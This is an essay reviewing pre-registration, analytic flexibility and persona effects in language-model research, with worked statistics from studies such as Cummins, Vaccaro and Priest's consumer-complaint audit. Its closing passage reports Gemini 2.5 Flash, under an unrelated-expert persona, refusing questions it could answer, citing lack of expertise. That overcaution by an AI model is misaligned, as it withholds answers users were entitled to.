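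Ten pairs of prompts, four models, three temperatures and three scoring rules make 360 possible versions of a study. Pre-registration is a dated record of the hypotheses, prompts, models and analysis, made before the confirmatory data (the data that test the hypotheses) exist. It aims to stop the researcher from choosing a version based on its results.

### Deliberate and innocent selection

In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) define the title term as adjusting prompts until a model gives the desired output. They also coin "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes) for changing prompts until the results fit a hypothesis. Their main advice is to avoid language models for most data analysis, which doesn't help a researcher who wants to study the model's own judgments.

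Kosch and Feger note that researchers can do this without meaning to. Suppose the first nurse prompt produces no gap. The researcher rereads it, notices that it never mentions patients, and adds a line about them. The change is sensible, but the researcher might not have reread the prompt if the expected gap had appeared. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths". Even a researcher who runs only one analysis has a multiple-comparisons problem if different results would have led to a different analysis.

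In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman suspects that most such selection is unintentional, since "people end up trying harder for the things they are invested in". She and her colleagues watched six doctoral students use a registration form for a prediction task, then asked what they would have tried if the final test had gone badly. Three described steps that could have biased the result if unreported, such as adjusting the model and reusing the test data, even though the researchers had already explained to all six why registration matters.

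### How far the configuration can move a result

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices matter when models are used in place of survey respondents. The human data came from 85 people who had answered one questionnaire about whether people get what they deserve and another about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated the same 85 people in 252 configurations, which combined nine models, several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions.

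The two questionnaires correlated at 0.26 in the human data. In the simulated data, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Changing only the temperature gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

Chance explains some of these differences, because each configuration simulated each person only once, and a correlation from 85 people has a standard error of about 0.1. But at temperature zero, where sampling adds little noise, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.37. A typical configuration was about as accurate as a small human sample. When Cummins used half of the participants to estimate the correlation in the other half, the median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the configurations. However, a researcher can try 252 configurations far more easily than 252 groups of people.

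Cummins then repeated part of a widely cited study by Argyle and colleagues, who had compared the associations among survey answers in human data and in GPT-3's simulated data. The two sets of associations had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins tried 66 configurations, and the 53 usable ones gave correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. The 0.84 came from a configuration with complete answers for fewer than 100 of the 500 respondents. Among configurations with complete answers for at least 100, the highest correlation was 0.78.

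Another research team measured how often configuration choices lead to wrong conclusions when models label texts for social science. The team repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing positions than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

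About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about 50% with the smallest. The 31% is the average of two error rates. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. These percentages are high partly because so many combinations were tried, at least 90 per hypothesis in the full set. The 26% error rate is more troubling because it applies to a configuration chosen without looking at the results. Pre-registering one configuration prevents a search for a favourable result, but it doesn't lower that error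 rate.

Neither study isolates persona effects. Cummins varied the demographic description along with the model, the settings and the layout, while the labelling study compared models and task prompts. Their figures measure how much configuration matters in general, and a persona study could be more or less sensitive to it.

### The case for registering experiments with AI agents

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues for preregistering behavioural experiments on AI agents because they are cheap to repeat and leave many choices open. Experiments on people also leave many choices open, but the expense of recruiting participants limits how many versions anyone can try. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed.

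Vaccaro demonstrates this with anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways to present the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 configurations. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people usually score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, none or the reverse. However, some of these choices, such as how far the anchor lies from the answer, may change the size of the effect itself, so the range may overstate how much the results depend on arbitrary decisions. Vaccaro presents it only as an illustration.

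The evidence that registration helps comes from research on people. In a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, though researchers who register may also differ in other ways. Vaccaro offers a registration template for AI experiments but doesn't test whether it reduces false findings.

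Horton and colleagues question pre-registration for experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds, writing that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that pre-registration matters more when costs are low, because researchers can more easily run many versions of an experiment and leave some unreported. Horton's argument would be stronger if critics routinely tried new prompts on published experiments, which is also cheap, but Vaccaro doubts that reviewers with deadlines will do it.

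Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem either. Anyone who reran the winning pair of prompts from the opening example would get the 0.65-point gap again, and the code wouldn't show the nine discarded pairs.

Pre-registration allows exploration as long as the researcher labels it. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of models under persuasion, registered two hypotheses and a stopping rule. One hypothesis was that models would state more confidence after a user pressed them, but their stated confidence fell. The other hypothesis also failed. The paper reports both failures and labels nearly all its other results exploratory.

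### What a persona study should fix in advance

Vaccaro's template asks for exact prompts, model versions, settings, exclusions and tests. A persona study also needs a rule for paraphrases, because the test depends on how many there are and who accepts them. For the policy example, a registration could contain these entries:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Persona texts | 20 descriptions of a nurse and 20 of an economist, word for word |
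| Rule for paraphrases | One model writes them, and two people who haven't seen any ratings must accept each one |
| Model versions | Full version names, provider and dates of access |
| Settings | Temperature 1, reasoning off, caching off, one run per prompt |
| Items | 50 listed proposals that the pilot did not use |
| Exclusions | Retry an unreadable answer once, then drop it |
| Primary outcome | Average nurse rating minus average economist rating |
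| Smallest effect of interest | 0.3 points |
| Test family | One confirmatory test, with every other test labelled exploratory |
| Stopping rule | 2,000 calls, with no analysis before the last one |

If the study has several confirmatory tests, the plan should also name the correction for them.

The choice of which answers to exclude can decide a result. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models leave out of clinical answers, tested whether each of six models scored above a threshold for omissions. The registered plan excluded empty answers and averaged the rest by scenario. The published analysis used individual answers and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones an omission score of 4. Under the registered plan, five of the six models exceeded the threshold and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08), so the changes altered the result for GPT-5.2. Readers can see this because the paper lists both analyses side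 by side.

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest gap that would matter in practice. Without it, a researcher can call any significant gap important, or treat any non-significant gap as proof that the personas are equivalent. An equivalence test checks whether the gap is smaller than this effect. One common version requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie within these bounds, here −0.3 and 0.3.

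With the variances assumed earlier, 20 wordings and 50 proposals give a standard error of about 0.12 points. The measured gap must be within about 0.1 points of zero to pass the equivalence test. If the true gap is zero, the test passes only about 60% of the time. A researcher who works this out before registering can still add wordings or proposals.

A stopping rule matters because adding data is easy. Suppose the researcher adds new wordings in ten equal batches, tests after each batch, and stops at the first p < 0.05. If the personas don't differ, about 19% of such studies will report an effect, compared with 5% if the researcher tests only once at the end.

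Researchers can also allow for changes to the plan by specifying in advance what will trigger them. For example, they could register a switch to a 100-point scale if more than half of the pilot ratings are 7. They can also register the stages of a project separately; Priest's complaint study had five registrations. Vaccaro's template includes the history of the pilot, such as how many prompts and models the researcher tried. Testing 15 prompts isn't necessarily wrong, but readers should know that the final prompt was one of 15.

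### Running the study before registering it

A registration's time stamp shows when the researcher filed the plan, but not whether they had already run the study. This is a problem in any field, though an experiment on people usually leaves traces such as recruitment records and payments. A researcher with access to a model can run the whole persona study in an afternoon, keep the version that worked and register it the next morning.

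Vaccaro's template requires researchers to confirm that they haven't started collecting data. This makes a false statement riskier, especially if they also have to share their logs, but Vaccaro accepts that researchers can still lie. Hullman likewise calls registration "still an honor system".

A researcher can also file several plans privately and publish the one that succeeds. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo.

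### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stronger safeguard. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible. The confirmatory test uses the first eligible model released after registration, so only someone with early access to that model could have searched for prompts that produce a desired result on it.

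They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, when AI authorship was very unlikely. In the other, models read what a person had eaten on two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. They should pick the later day about half the time.

The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models, some with slanted instructions. They counted a configuration as a hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. Of the configurations that hacked one model, 17 of 23 failed on the next model in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diet task. In the registered test, on Grok 4.20, six of seven failed.

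To judge these results, we need to know how often any configuration crossed the threshold, whether or not it had hacked the previous model. The published results give these rates:

| | Reviews | Diet |
|---|---|---|
| All usable results that crossed the threshold | 12% | 24% |
| Hacks that crossed it again on the next model | 26% | 27% |

In the diet task, a configuration that had hacked one model was hardly more likely than any other to hack the next. Many of these hacks may have been luck. Choosing by coin toss would pick the later day for at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, the level needed for p < 0.05 with 100 pairs. A lucky result would also tend to disappear on new pairs with the same model, so these results don't show that a new model is needed.

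In the review task, hacks carried over from one model to the next about twice as often as the overall rate would predict. Some configurations therefore gave misleading results with successive models, and waiting for the next release would not have prevented this.

Thomas and colleagues also checked whether the method misses real effects. They resampled the diet data so that the later day had fewer calories more often. The next model detected the effect about as often as a second test of the same model did.

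A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model. Waiting without registering would not be enough, because four of the six models released after registration had at least one configuration that produced a false result.

For persona research, the larger problem is that the new model may truly differ. A persona effect is a property of a particular model, unlike whether a person wrote a review in 2020, which is the same whichever model reads it. Zhou and colleagues found that one model's persona effects predicted another's only moderately well. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a registered study of personas in code generation, also found that the effects differed significantly between models on its main outcome.

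If the nurse effect disappears in the next model, it may have been an artefact of the original prompts or real only in the old model. To tell which, a researcher can register two tests, one on the new model and one on the old model with new wordings and proposals. If the effect recurs only in the old model, it is probably specific to that model. If it recurs in neither, the original result was probably luck or selection, provided the tests were large enough to detect the effect.

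### Held-out items, frozen code and multiverse analysis

Held-out items are the easiest alternative because the researcher can test them immediately on the same model. Cummins did this with human participants, choosing the best configuration on one half and checking it on the other. In the study with 85 people, the chosen configuration missed the human correlation by only 0.003 in the first half but by 0.38 in the second. In the reanalysis of Argyle's study, with 500 respondents, the chosen configuration's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Small samples make it easy to choose a configuration that fits by chance.

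*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of language models' self-descriptions, settled its claims using one set of evaluations, then tested them on another. Most held, but one difference fell from 0.22 in the first set to −0.01 in the second.

It also matters who writes the held-out items and when. Zhou and colleagues wrote 45 evaluation questions after seeing an earlier result, but fixed them before running the models. For a replication, they had 45 more written without access to any results. The second set is the stricter test because knowledge of the results could not have influenced it. Any held-out set loses its value once the researcher has seen the results and changed the prompt.

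Freezing the code prevents later changes to the scoring and analysis. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) registered its plan with a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, so that any edit to the file would change the hash. Under the plan, any recorded deviation would make every claim descriptive. One deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdicts for that study. But freezing the code doesn't show which prompts the researcher tried beforehand.

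A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. A specification curve plots them from the smallest effect to the largest and marks which choices produced each one. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) used the method to examine 960 combinations of classifiers, statistical tests and other decisions in one earlier study. In the policy example, the researcher could report the nurse effect under every model, temperature and scoring rule. This would show whether the effect appeared only when a judge model scored the prose.

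The researcher still has to decide which combinations are defensible. Thomas and colleagues criticise robustness checks because a researcher can choose the ones that agree. The share of favourable results is also easy to change. If the nurse effect appears in one of three models, adding four closely related versions of that model could raise the share from 33% to 71% without adding much evidence.

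Registering the grid of combinations and the rule for summarising it removes much of this freedom, and both Vaccaro and Cummins recommend it. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which used AI agents to reanalyse 324 papers, similarly required one agent to fix the grid and the statistical method before any agent could estimate an alternative.

A small exploratory study doesn't need all of these checks. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that stronger claims need stronger checks, and that policy guidance needs the strongest.

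### Flaws that remain after registration

A hypothesis can pass a pre-registered decision rule on narrower evidence than the verdict suggests. In the code generation study, one hypothesis counted as supported on a model if at least one of two engineer personas produced a large enough increase. It passed on Claude Opus because Ron, a minimalist engineer, had an effect of 1.11 standard deviations. Maya, the other engineer, had an effect of −0.07, so the result is evidence about Ron and not about engineers in general. The paper says that Ron alone drove the increase, and readers can check this using the published rule.

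Pre-registration also can't remove a confound from the prompts, such as the word "caring" in every nurse description. Testing the next model may not help, because it may respond to the word the same way.

Registration also can't make up for having only one wording per persona. It would remove the 0.65-point bias from picking the best of ten prompt pairs. But under the same assumptions and with no true persona effect, a single pair chosen in advance would still show a gap of about 0.34 points on average, in either direction. The researcher therefore has to register several wordings of each persona.

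## What does an audit with all these controls find?

Few studies combine repeated runs, paraphrases, positive controls and registered hypotheses. Priest's study of consumer complaints does, but its personas differ from the nurse and the economist because they belong to the people who wrote the complaints. A persona reaches the model that decides the remedy only through the writing style. The prompt gives that model the same role, an impartial bank complaint assessor, for every complaint. The results therefore concern how a model treats different writers, but the method for separating persona effects from noise is the same.

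### From one complaint to 72 versions

The complaints came from a public database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, which combined two ages, three places (urban, suburban and rural), two education levels and three levels of socioeconomic status. This produced 72 versions of each complaint.

Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged only the versions they had written, so a difference between their judgments may come from the texts. The third system, Jev, judged both sets. Jev is a "System One" model, a type that *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes as answering typed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. For example, it might give the three options probabilities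 of 70%, 25% and 5%.

Jev scored every text under all six orders of the three options, and its top choice stayed the same every time for 85% of texts. Priest also had it score 1,000 unchanged texts a second time to measure run-to-run noise.

The prompt stated that 66% of complaints need no action, 31% a non-monetary remedy and 3% a payment. GPT-4o-mini still awarded a payment in 8.6% of cases, and GPT-5-mini in 11.4%. A prompt without those figures might have produced different rates and gaps.

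Priest explored the data on 2,000 complaints, registered hypotheses, and tested them once on 1,000 new complaints that no model had rewritten or scored before. Later registrations covered the positive controls and the fact audit. Several of the most interesting results are post hoc, meaning that Priest planned the analysis after seeing the main results:

| Result | Planned |
|---|---|
| Versions in different styles are 1.1% further apart than versions in the same style | Before |
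| 9 of 12 predicted differences between styles hold | Before |
| Changed facts move decisions at least five times as much as style | Before |
| Two auditors look for facts that the rewrites changed | Before |
| Shares of variance for style, rewriting model and noise | Post hoc |
| Group gaps are smaller than one percentage point | Post hoc |
| 2.6% to 6.3% of style pairs receive different monetary decisions | Post hoc |

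### A distance is not a variance share

The registered test used total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and halves the sum. If Jev gives 70%, 25% and 5% for one text and 60%, 33% and 7% for another, the distance is (0.10 + 0.08 + 0.02)/2 = 0.10. These were the averages on the held-out complaints:

| Two scorings of the same complaint | Average distance |
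|---|---|
| Identical text | 0.021 |
| Identical text, options in reverse order | 0.058 |
| One version from each rewriting model, same style | 0.091 |
| One version from each rewriting model, different styles | 0.092 |

Priest had predicted that the last two would differ by less than 5%. Before rounding, they differed by 1.1% (95% interval 0.7% to 1.5%).

It would be wrong to conclude that style explains 1.1% of the variance. Distances grow roughly with the square root of variance, so they understate a source's share. In the simplest case, with one normally distributed score, a style effect that makes up a share s of the variance multiplies the distance by

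1/√(1 − s)

A share of 30% would raise the distance by only 20%. The registered limit of a 5% increase would have allowed a share of about 9%, so passing that test was weaker evidence of a small style effect than the 5% figure suggests.

The post hoc analysis estimated the shares directly. It fitted a crossed variance model, of the kind used earlier for personas and wordings, to the payment probabilities from Jev. The data had one score for each combination of complaint, style, rewriting model and option order, or 432,000 scores. Leaving out the differences between complaints, the variance divided as follows:

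| Source | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Style effects shared by both rewriting models | 1.6% | not given for the sum |
| Which model rewrote the complaint | 47% | 42% to 52% |
| Complaint × style × rewriting model | 39% | 35% to 43% |
| Option order and inference noise | 12% | 11% to 14% |

Other interactions with style added less than 0.1%.

Of the 1.6%, 1.5% comes from styles that help some complaints and hurt others, in a pattern that appears in both models' rewrites. A style that raised the payment probability equally for every complaint would contribute to the main effect of style, which is only 0.04%.

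The 47% means that one model's 36 versions of a complaint tend to score higher than the other model's 36. For example, GPT-5-mini's versions might average a 20% chance of payment and GPT-4o-mini's 10%, whatever the style. The interval from 42% to 52% reflects only the choice of complaints, because Priest resampled complaints and not rewriting models. The study used only two rewriting models, so the share could be quite different for a wider set.

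A study with only one rewriting model would have counted the 47% as part of the differences between complaints and the 39% as part of the shared style effects. Style would then have appeared to explain about three quarters of the remaining variance (40.5 of 53 points).

### Why nobody can divide the 39%

Suppose Jev gives these payment probabilities to four versions of one complaint:

| | Rewritten by model A | Rewritten by model B |
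|---|---|---|
| High-school style | 10% | 20% |
| College style | 20% | 10% |

Both styles average 15%, and so do both rewriting models. All the variation is therefore in the interaction between style and rewriting model. One explanation is a persona effect that depends on the rewriting model, with A's way of writing in the college-educated style helping this complaint and B's hurting it. The other is that A's college version happens to describe the disputed fee more clearly, and a second rewrite by A in the same style might not.

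Each cell contains a single text, so both explanations fit the table equally well. The six option orders can't distinguish them, because they all use the same text. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) had a similar limit, because its crossed design had one observation per cell, which left the highest-order interaction mixed with residual error.

A second text from the same model, for the same complaint and style, would separate the two. If A's college versions score 20% and 19% and its high-school versions 10% and 11%, the persona effect is real for that rewriting model. If the second pair comes out at 9% and 21%, the wording was responsible. Over many complaints, with y₁ and y₂ as the scores of the two texts,

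wording variance = ½ × average of (y₁ − y₂)² − inference noise

If that came to 35 of the 39 points, the remaining 4 would come from persona effects specific to one rewriting model. Rewriting 100 complaints a second time would require 7,200 more texts, a tenth as many as in the held-out sample.

The second text has to be newly generated. Anand collected three judgments per cell for the same reason, but the service at first returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeats, so the noise appeared to be zero.

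Priest attributes most of the 39% to paraphrase. This is plausible, because otherwise the persona effects specific to one rewriting model would have to be more than 20 times as large as those both models share. But it is still a judgment. Based on the design alone, style's share could be anywhere from 1.6% to about 41%.

### Testing whether a gap is small

GPT-4o-mini awarded a payment 0.47 percentage points more often to college-educated styles than to high-school styles (95% interval 0.08 to 0.83). The gap is statistically significant because the interval excludes zero. The whole interval is also below one percentage point, so the data support the claim that the gap is smaller than that.

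This second claim calls for an equivalence test, with one point as the smallest effect of interest. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual version as two one-sided tests: the data must reject a true gap of +1 or more and also a true gap of −1 or less. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.19, which gives

(0.47 − 1)/0.19 = −2.8  and  (0.47 + 1)/0.19 = 7.7

To pass each test, the estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors from that test's margin, which is the one-tailed 5% threshold. It passes both. Because each test puts its whole 5% in one tail, the matching interval is the 90% interval, here about 0.16 to 0.78.

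A gap can differ from zero and still be too small to matter, so there are four possible outcomes. Two come from Priest's study. The others come from Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, who sent five models identical job applications under names that signalled different races. The margin of one point is Priest's, applied to all four gaps:

| Gap, in percentage points | 95% interval | Different from zero? | Smaller than 1 point? |
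|---|---|---|---|
| Payments by education, 0.47 | 0.08 to 0.83 | Yes | Yes |
| Payments by status, all 3,000 complaints, 0.84 | 0.56 to 1.11 | Yes | Not shown |
| Shortlisting by name, −0.2 | −0.5 to 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Shortlisting by name, answer sent as a software command, 1.5 | −1.2 to 4.2 | No | Not shown |

Neither of the last two gaps is significant, but the third result is evidence that any gap is small, while the fourth is compatible with both no gap and a gap of four points. Reporting both as "no effect" would hide that difference. Lakens found the phrase "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based it on a nonsignificant result.

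Priest mostly avoids this mistake. One registered hypothesis was that sending the most uncertain 20% of cases to a human would affect some styles more than others. The test gave p = 0.32, and the paper reports a failure to detect a disparity instead of claiming there is none.

Very large samples create the opposite problem, because even trivial gaps become statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which had more than 11,000 paired trials, therefore tested for equivalence rather than difference.

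### Margins chosen after the results

Priest set three margins after seeing the confirmatory results: a gap under one percentage point, a ratio between the groups' payment rates above 0.80, and a Cohen's h (a standardised difference between two proportions) under 0.2. GPT-4o-mini's education gap passes all three, but the margins allow very different amounts of inequality. If the favoured group receives payments 8.9% of the time, the other group's rate could fall to 7.9% under the first margin, 7.1% under the second and 4.1% under the third, which is less than half the favoured group's rate.

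Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, show why choosing the margin after seeing the data is a problem. If a 90% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, a researcher who then sets the margin at 0.51 will find equivalence, and anyone who always sets the margin just beyond the interval will find it in every dataset. Campbell and Gustafson argue that the margin has to be independent of the data, and that setting it in advance is the surest way to guarantee this, though not the only one.

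By that standard, Priest's ratio of 0.80 is the easiest margin to defend, because it comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. But Priest took the rule from hiring, and even under those guidelines smaller differences can matter. The one-point margin has no such outside source, and it affected what data Priest collected. Priest registered a larger test of whether Jev and GPT-4o-mini differ in how unequally they treat styles, then cancelled it 12 minutes later on the grounds that any difference it could confirm would be below one point.

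Priest calls the margins descriptive benchmarks and leaves open whether gaps of this size matter. The 0.47-point estimate and its interval don't depend on the margins, but choosing the margins late weakens the inference that a gap below one point is too small to care about.

A margin fixed early can still be a poor one. Campbell and Gustafson describe trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran that met their registered margin of two percentage points. A US advisory committee later judged the margin too generous, and the regulator refused approval, partly because of the margin and partly because of possible liver damage.

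A researcher without a defensible margin can report the interval, as Campbell and Gustafson recommend. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, would replace the test with the smallest margin the data support, which is about 0.78 points for the education gap. Readers can then compare that figure with the threshold that suits their own decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds", which rule out larger effects without implying that smaller ones are negligible.

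Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from an earlier study before running their tests, so the margins did not depend on the new results. That study had found that models rated Black applicants for charitable aid 0.090 points higher on a five-point scale. In hiring, lending and medical triage, the new data put any such advantage at no more than 0.084 points, just inside the margin. This shows that any advantage was smaller than the one in the earlier study, but it could still be large enough to matter.

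### Would the systems have noticed anything?

Small style gaps would mean little if the systems hardly read the complaints. Priest therefore had GPT-4o-mini edit the facts in 200 complaints. One edit added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, and another made the problem the writer's own fault. Scoring no action as 0, a non-monetary remedy as 1 and a payment as 2, the difference between the two edits was far larger than any style gap:

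| System | Effect of the facts | Largest style gap (approximate) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.58 | 0.032 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.28 | 0.003 | 387 |
| Jev | 1.06 | 0.014 | 75 |

GPT-4o-mini responded more strongly to facts than GPT-5-mini did, despite GPT-5-mini's ratio of 387. That ratio is high because GPT-5-mini's style gap is close to zero, and a slightly different estimate of the gap would change it a great deal. The edits that blamed the writer also changed more than the facts, because they made the complaint sound less confident and less coherent.

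These controls show that the audit can detect large effects, but not whether it could detect effects as small as the style gaps. A researcher can check this by planting effects of several sizes. Vohra and Ravikiran added known disparities to rankings of emergency patients. Their test estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, clearly above zero. It estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval, from −0.07 to 0.22, included zero, so the test could not reliably detect disparities that small.

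### Did the rewrites change the facts?

The style gaps might also come from altered facts. If a model turned "the bank charged me twice" into "I think the bank may have charged me twice" only in some styles, a lower payment rate for those styles would be a reasonable response to a weaker claim.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, which were not among the study's decision systems, compared all 36 of GPT-4o-mini's versions of each of 40 complaints with the original, without seeing any decisions. Claude flagged a material change in 3.3% of versions and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. They agreed poorly on which versions had changed, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.16, where 1 is perfect. Both had flagged at least 98% of the deliberate edits that strengthened or weakened a complaint, but those were much easier to spot than a softened claim.

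Priest then dropped every version that either auditor had flagged or that had a changed dollar amount. The gaps between styles hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's status gap, for example, went from 0.045 to 0.047 on the scale from 0 to 2. With only 40 complaints, these gaps are imprecise, and subtle changes that both auditors missed would remain in the data.

In a separate analysis of the held-out complaints, facts also played a minor role. Measured features of delivery, such as grammar and politeness, accounted for 0.014 of GPT-4o-mini's education gap of 0.032, organisation for 0.010, and content for only 0.002. These are statistical associations and don't establish which feature caused the gap.

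### Small gaps between groups, unstable decisions for individuals

Priest also compared decisions on pairs of versions of the same complaint, each in a different style. Only one of the two versions received a payment in 3.8% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% for GPT-5-mini. The rate for Jev was 2.6% to 3.3% when Priest set its threshold so that it made as many payments as the GPT system on the same texts. Across all 36 styles, 14.6% of complaints received a payment in some styles but not others with GPT-4o-mini, and 22.9% did with GPT-5-mini.

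These rates are several times the largest group gap, because opposite changes cancel in a gap but not in a disagreement rate. Take 1,000 complaints, each in a college version and a high-school version. Suppose 22 receive a payment only in the college version and 17 only in the high-school version:

gap = (22 − 17)/1,000 = 0.5 percentage points

disagreement = (22 + 17)/1,000 = 3.9%

An audit that reported only the gap between groups would show that the system treated them nearly equally, even though the decisions for 39 people depended on the version. The variance results for Jev are consistent with this, since nearly all of its shared style effects differed from one complaint to the next.

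*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) found that switching on reasoning produced a similar split. The gap between groups grew in four of nine scenarios, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one. With reasoning on, changing only the group flipped individual decisions more often in every scenario.

A high disagreement rate is not evidence of a persona effect, however, because a system can also disagree with itself about an identical text. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out how the two combine. If a system approves a case with probability p₁ under one description and p₂ under another, and decides each once, then

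chance of disagreement = average noise floor + (p₂ − p₁)²

The noise floor for a description is the chance that two runs with it disagree, 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of approval. If changing the description raises the chance of approval from 45% to 55%, the flip rate is 50.5%, only one point above the floor of 49.5%. A real effect of ten points can therefore be almost undetectable in the flip rate, so a flip rate no higher than the floor doesn't show that a system is fair. A test that uses the direction of each flip, such as McNemar's, is better at detecting a consistent effect, although it can miss effects that run in opposite directions on different cases.

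The floor can be substantial. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 unchanged patient cases, two runs of the same case disagreed about an action 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs, for which the agent had no criteria.

For the complaints, rewording may not have caused all of the 3.8% disagreement between styles. When GPT-4o-mini decided the original style versions of 100 complaints again two days later, the remedy changed for 2.8% of the texts. Some of those changes did not involve a payment, so the noise floor for payments is at most 2.8% on that sample. Noise could therefore account for anything from almost none to about three quarters of the disagreement. The paper gives no comparable figure for GPT-5-mini, which had the highest disagreement. Priest counts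 this noise as part of the instability, which is reasonable from the complainant's side.

The same distinction matters for remedies. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the style versions of 500 complaints into one plain, polite style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%, although a same-day check on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm either reduction. The rewriting reversed Jev's age and education gaps, leaving them nearly as large in the opposite direction. It did not clearly make individual decisions more stable for either system. Taking a majority vote over three standard styles lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement on payments only from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be chance.

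## Which kinds of judgment do personas change?

Priest's audit covered one kind of decision, the remedy for a complaint. Other researchers have given personas to models that answer exam questions, rate texts and images, grade other systems' work or carry out open-ended tasks. Their results differ widely, partly because the tasks and study methods differ. Few of these researchers ran a prompt more than once, and few reworded a persona.

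### Questions with known answers

If an expert persona helps a model use what it knows, the benefit should show up on hard exam questions. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. The models answered without a persona, as one of eight experts (such as "a world-class expert in Physics"), or as a layperson, a young child or a toddler. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

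No expert persona significantly raised any model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, the expert personas did not help five of the six models, and accuracy fell significantly in nine cases. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored higher with all five experts, and the engineering expert raised its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 14.8, p = 0.002).

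Run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain that gain, because with 7,500 answers per prompt, the margin of error from noise alone is at most 1.6 points on the difference. The choice of comparisons is a bigger concern. Testing five expert personas on six models makes 30 tests, and a p-value of 0.002 just misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0017. The agreement among the five personas is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five are compared with the same baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

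The low-knowledge personas often lowered accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, all three lowered it for o4-mini, and the toddler lowered it for GPT-4o. These personas serve as a positive control for those models. But the young child's description includes "sometimes mixes things up", so a model that makes more mistakes may be doing what the prompt implies. The same persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points (p = 0.005). This could easily be luck, because three low-knowledge personas and six models make 18 tests, which puts the Bonferroni threshold at 0.0028.

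A persona can also lower a model's score by making it refuse questions it could otherwise answer correctly. When given the persona of an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.6 out of 25 runs per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that would otherwise get 70% right would score about 40% at that refusal rate.

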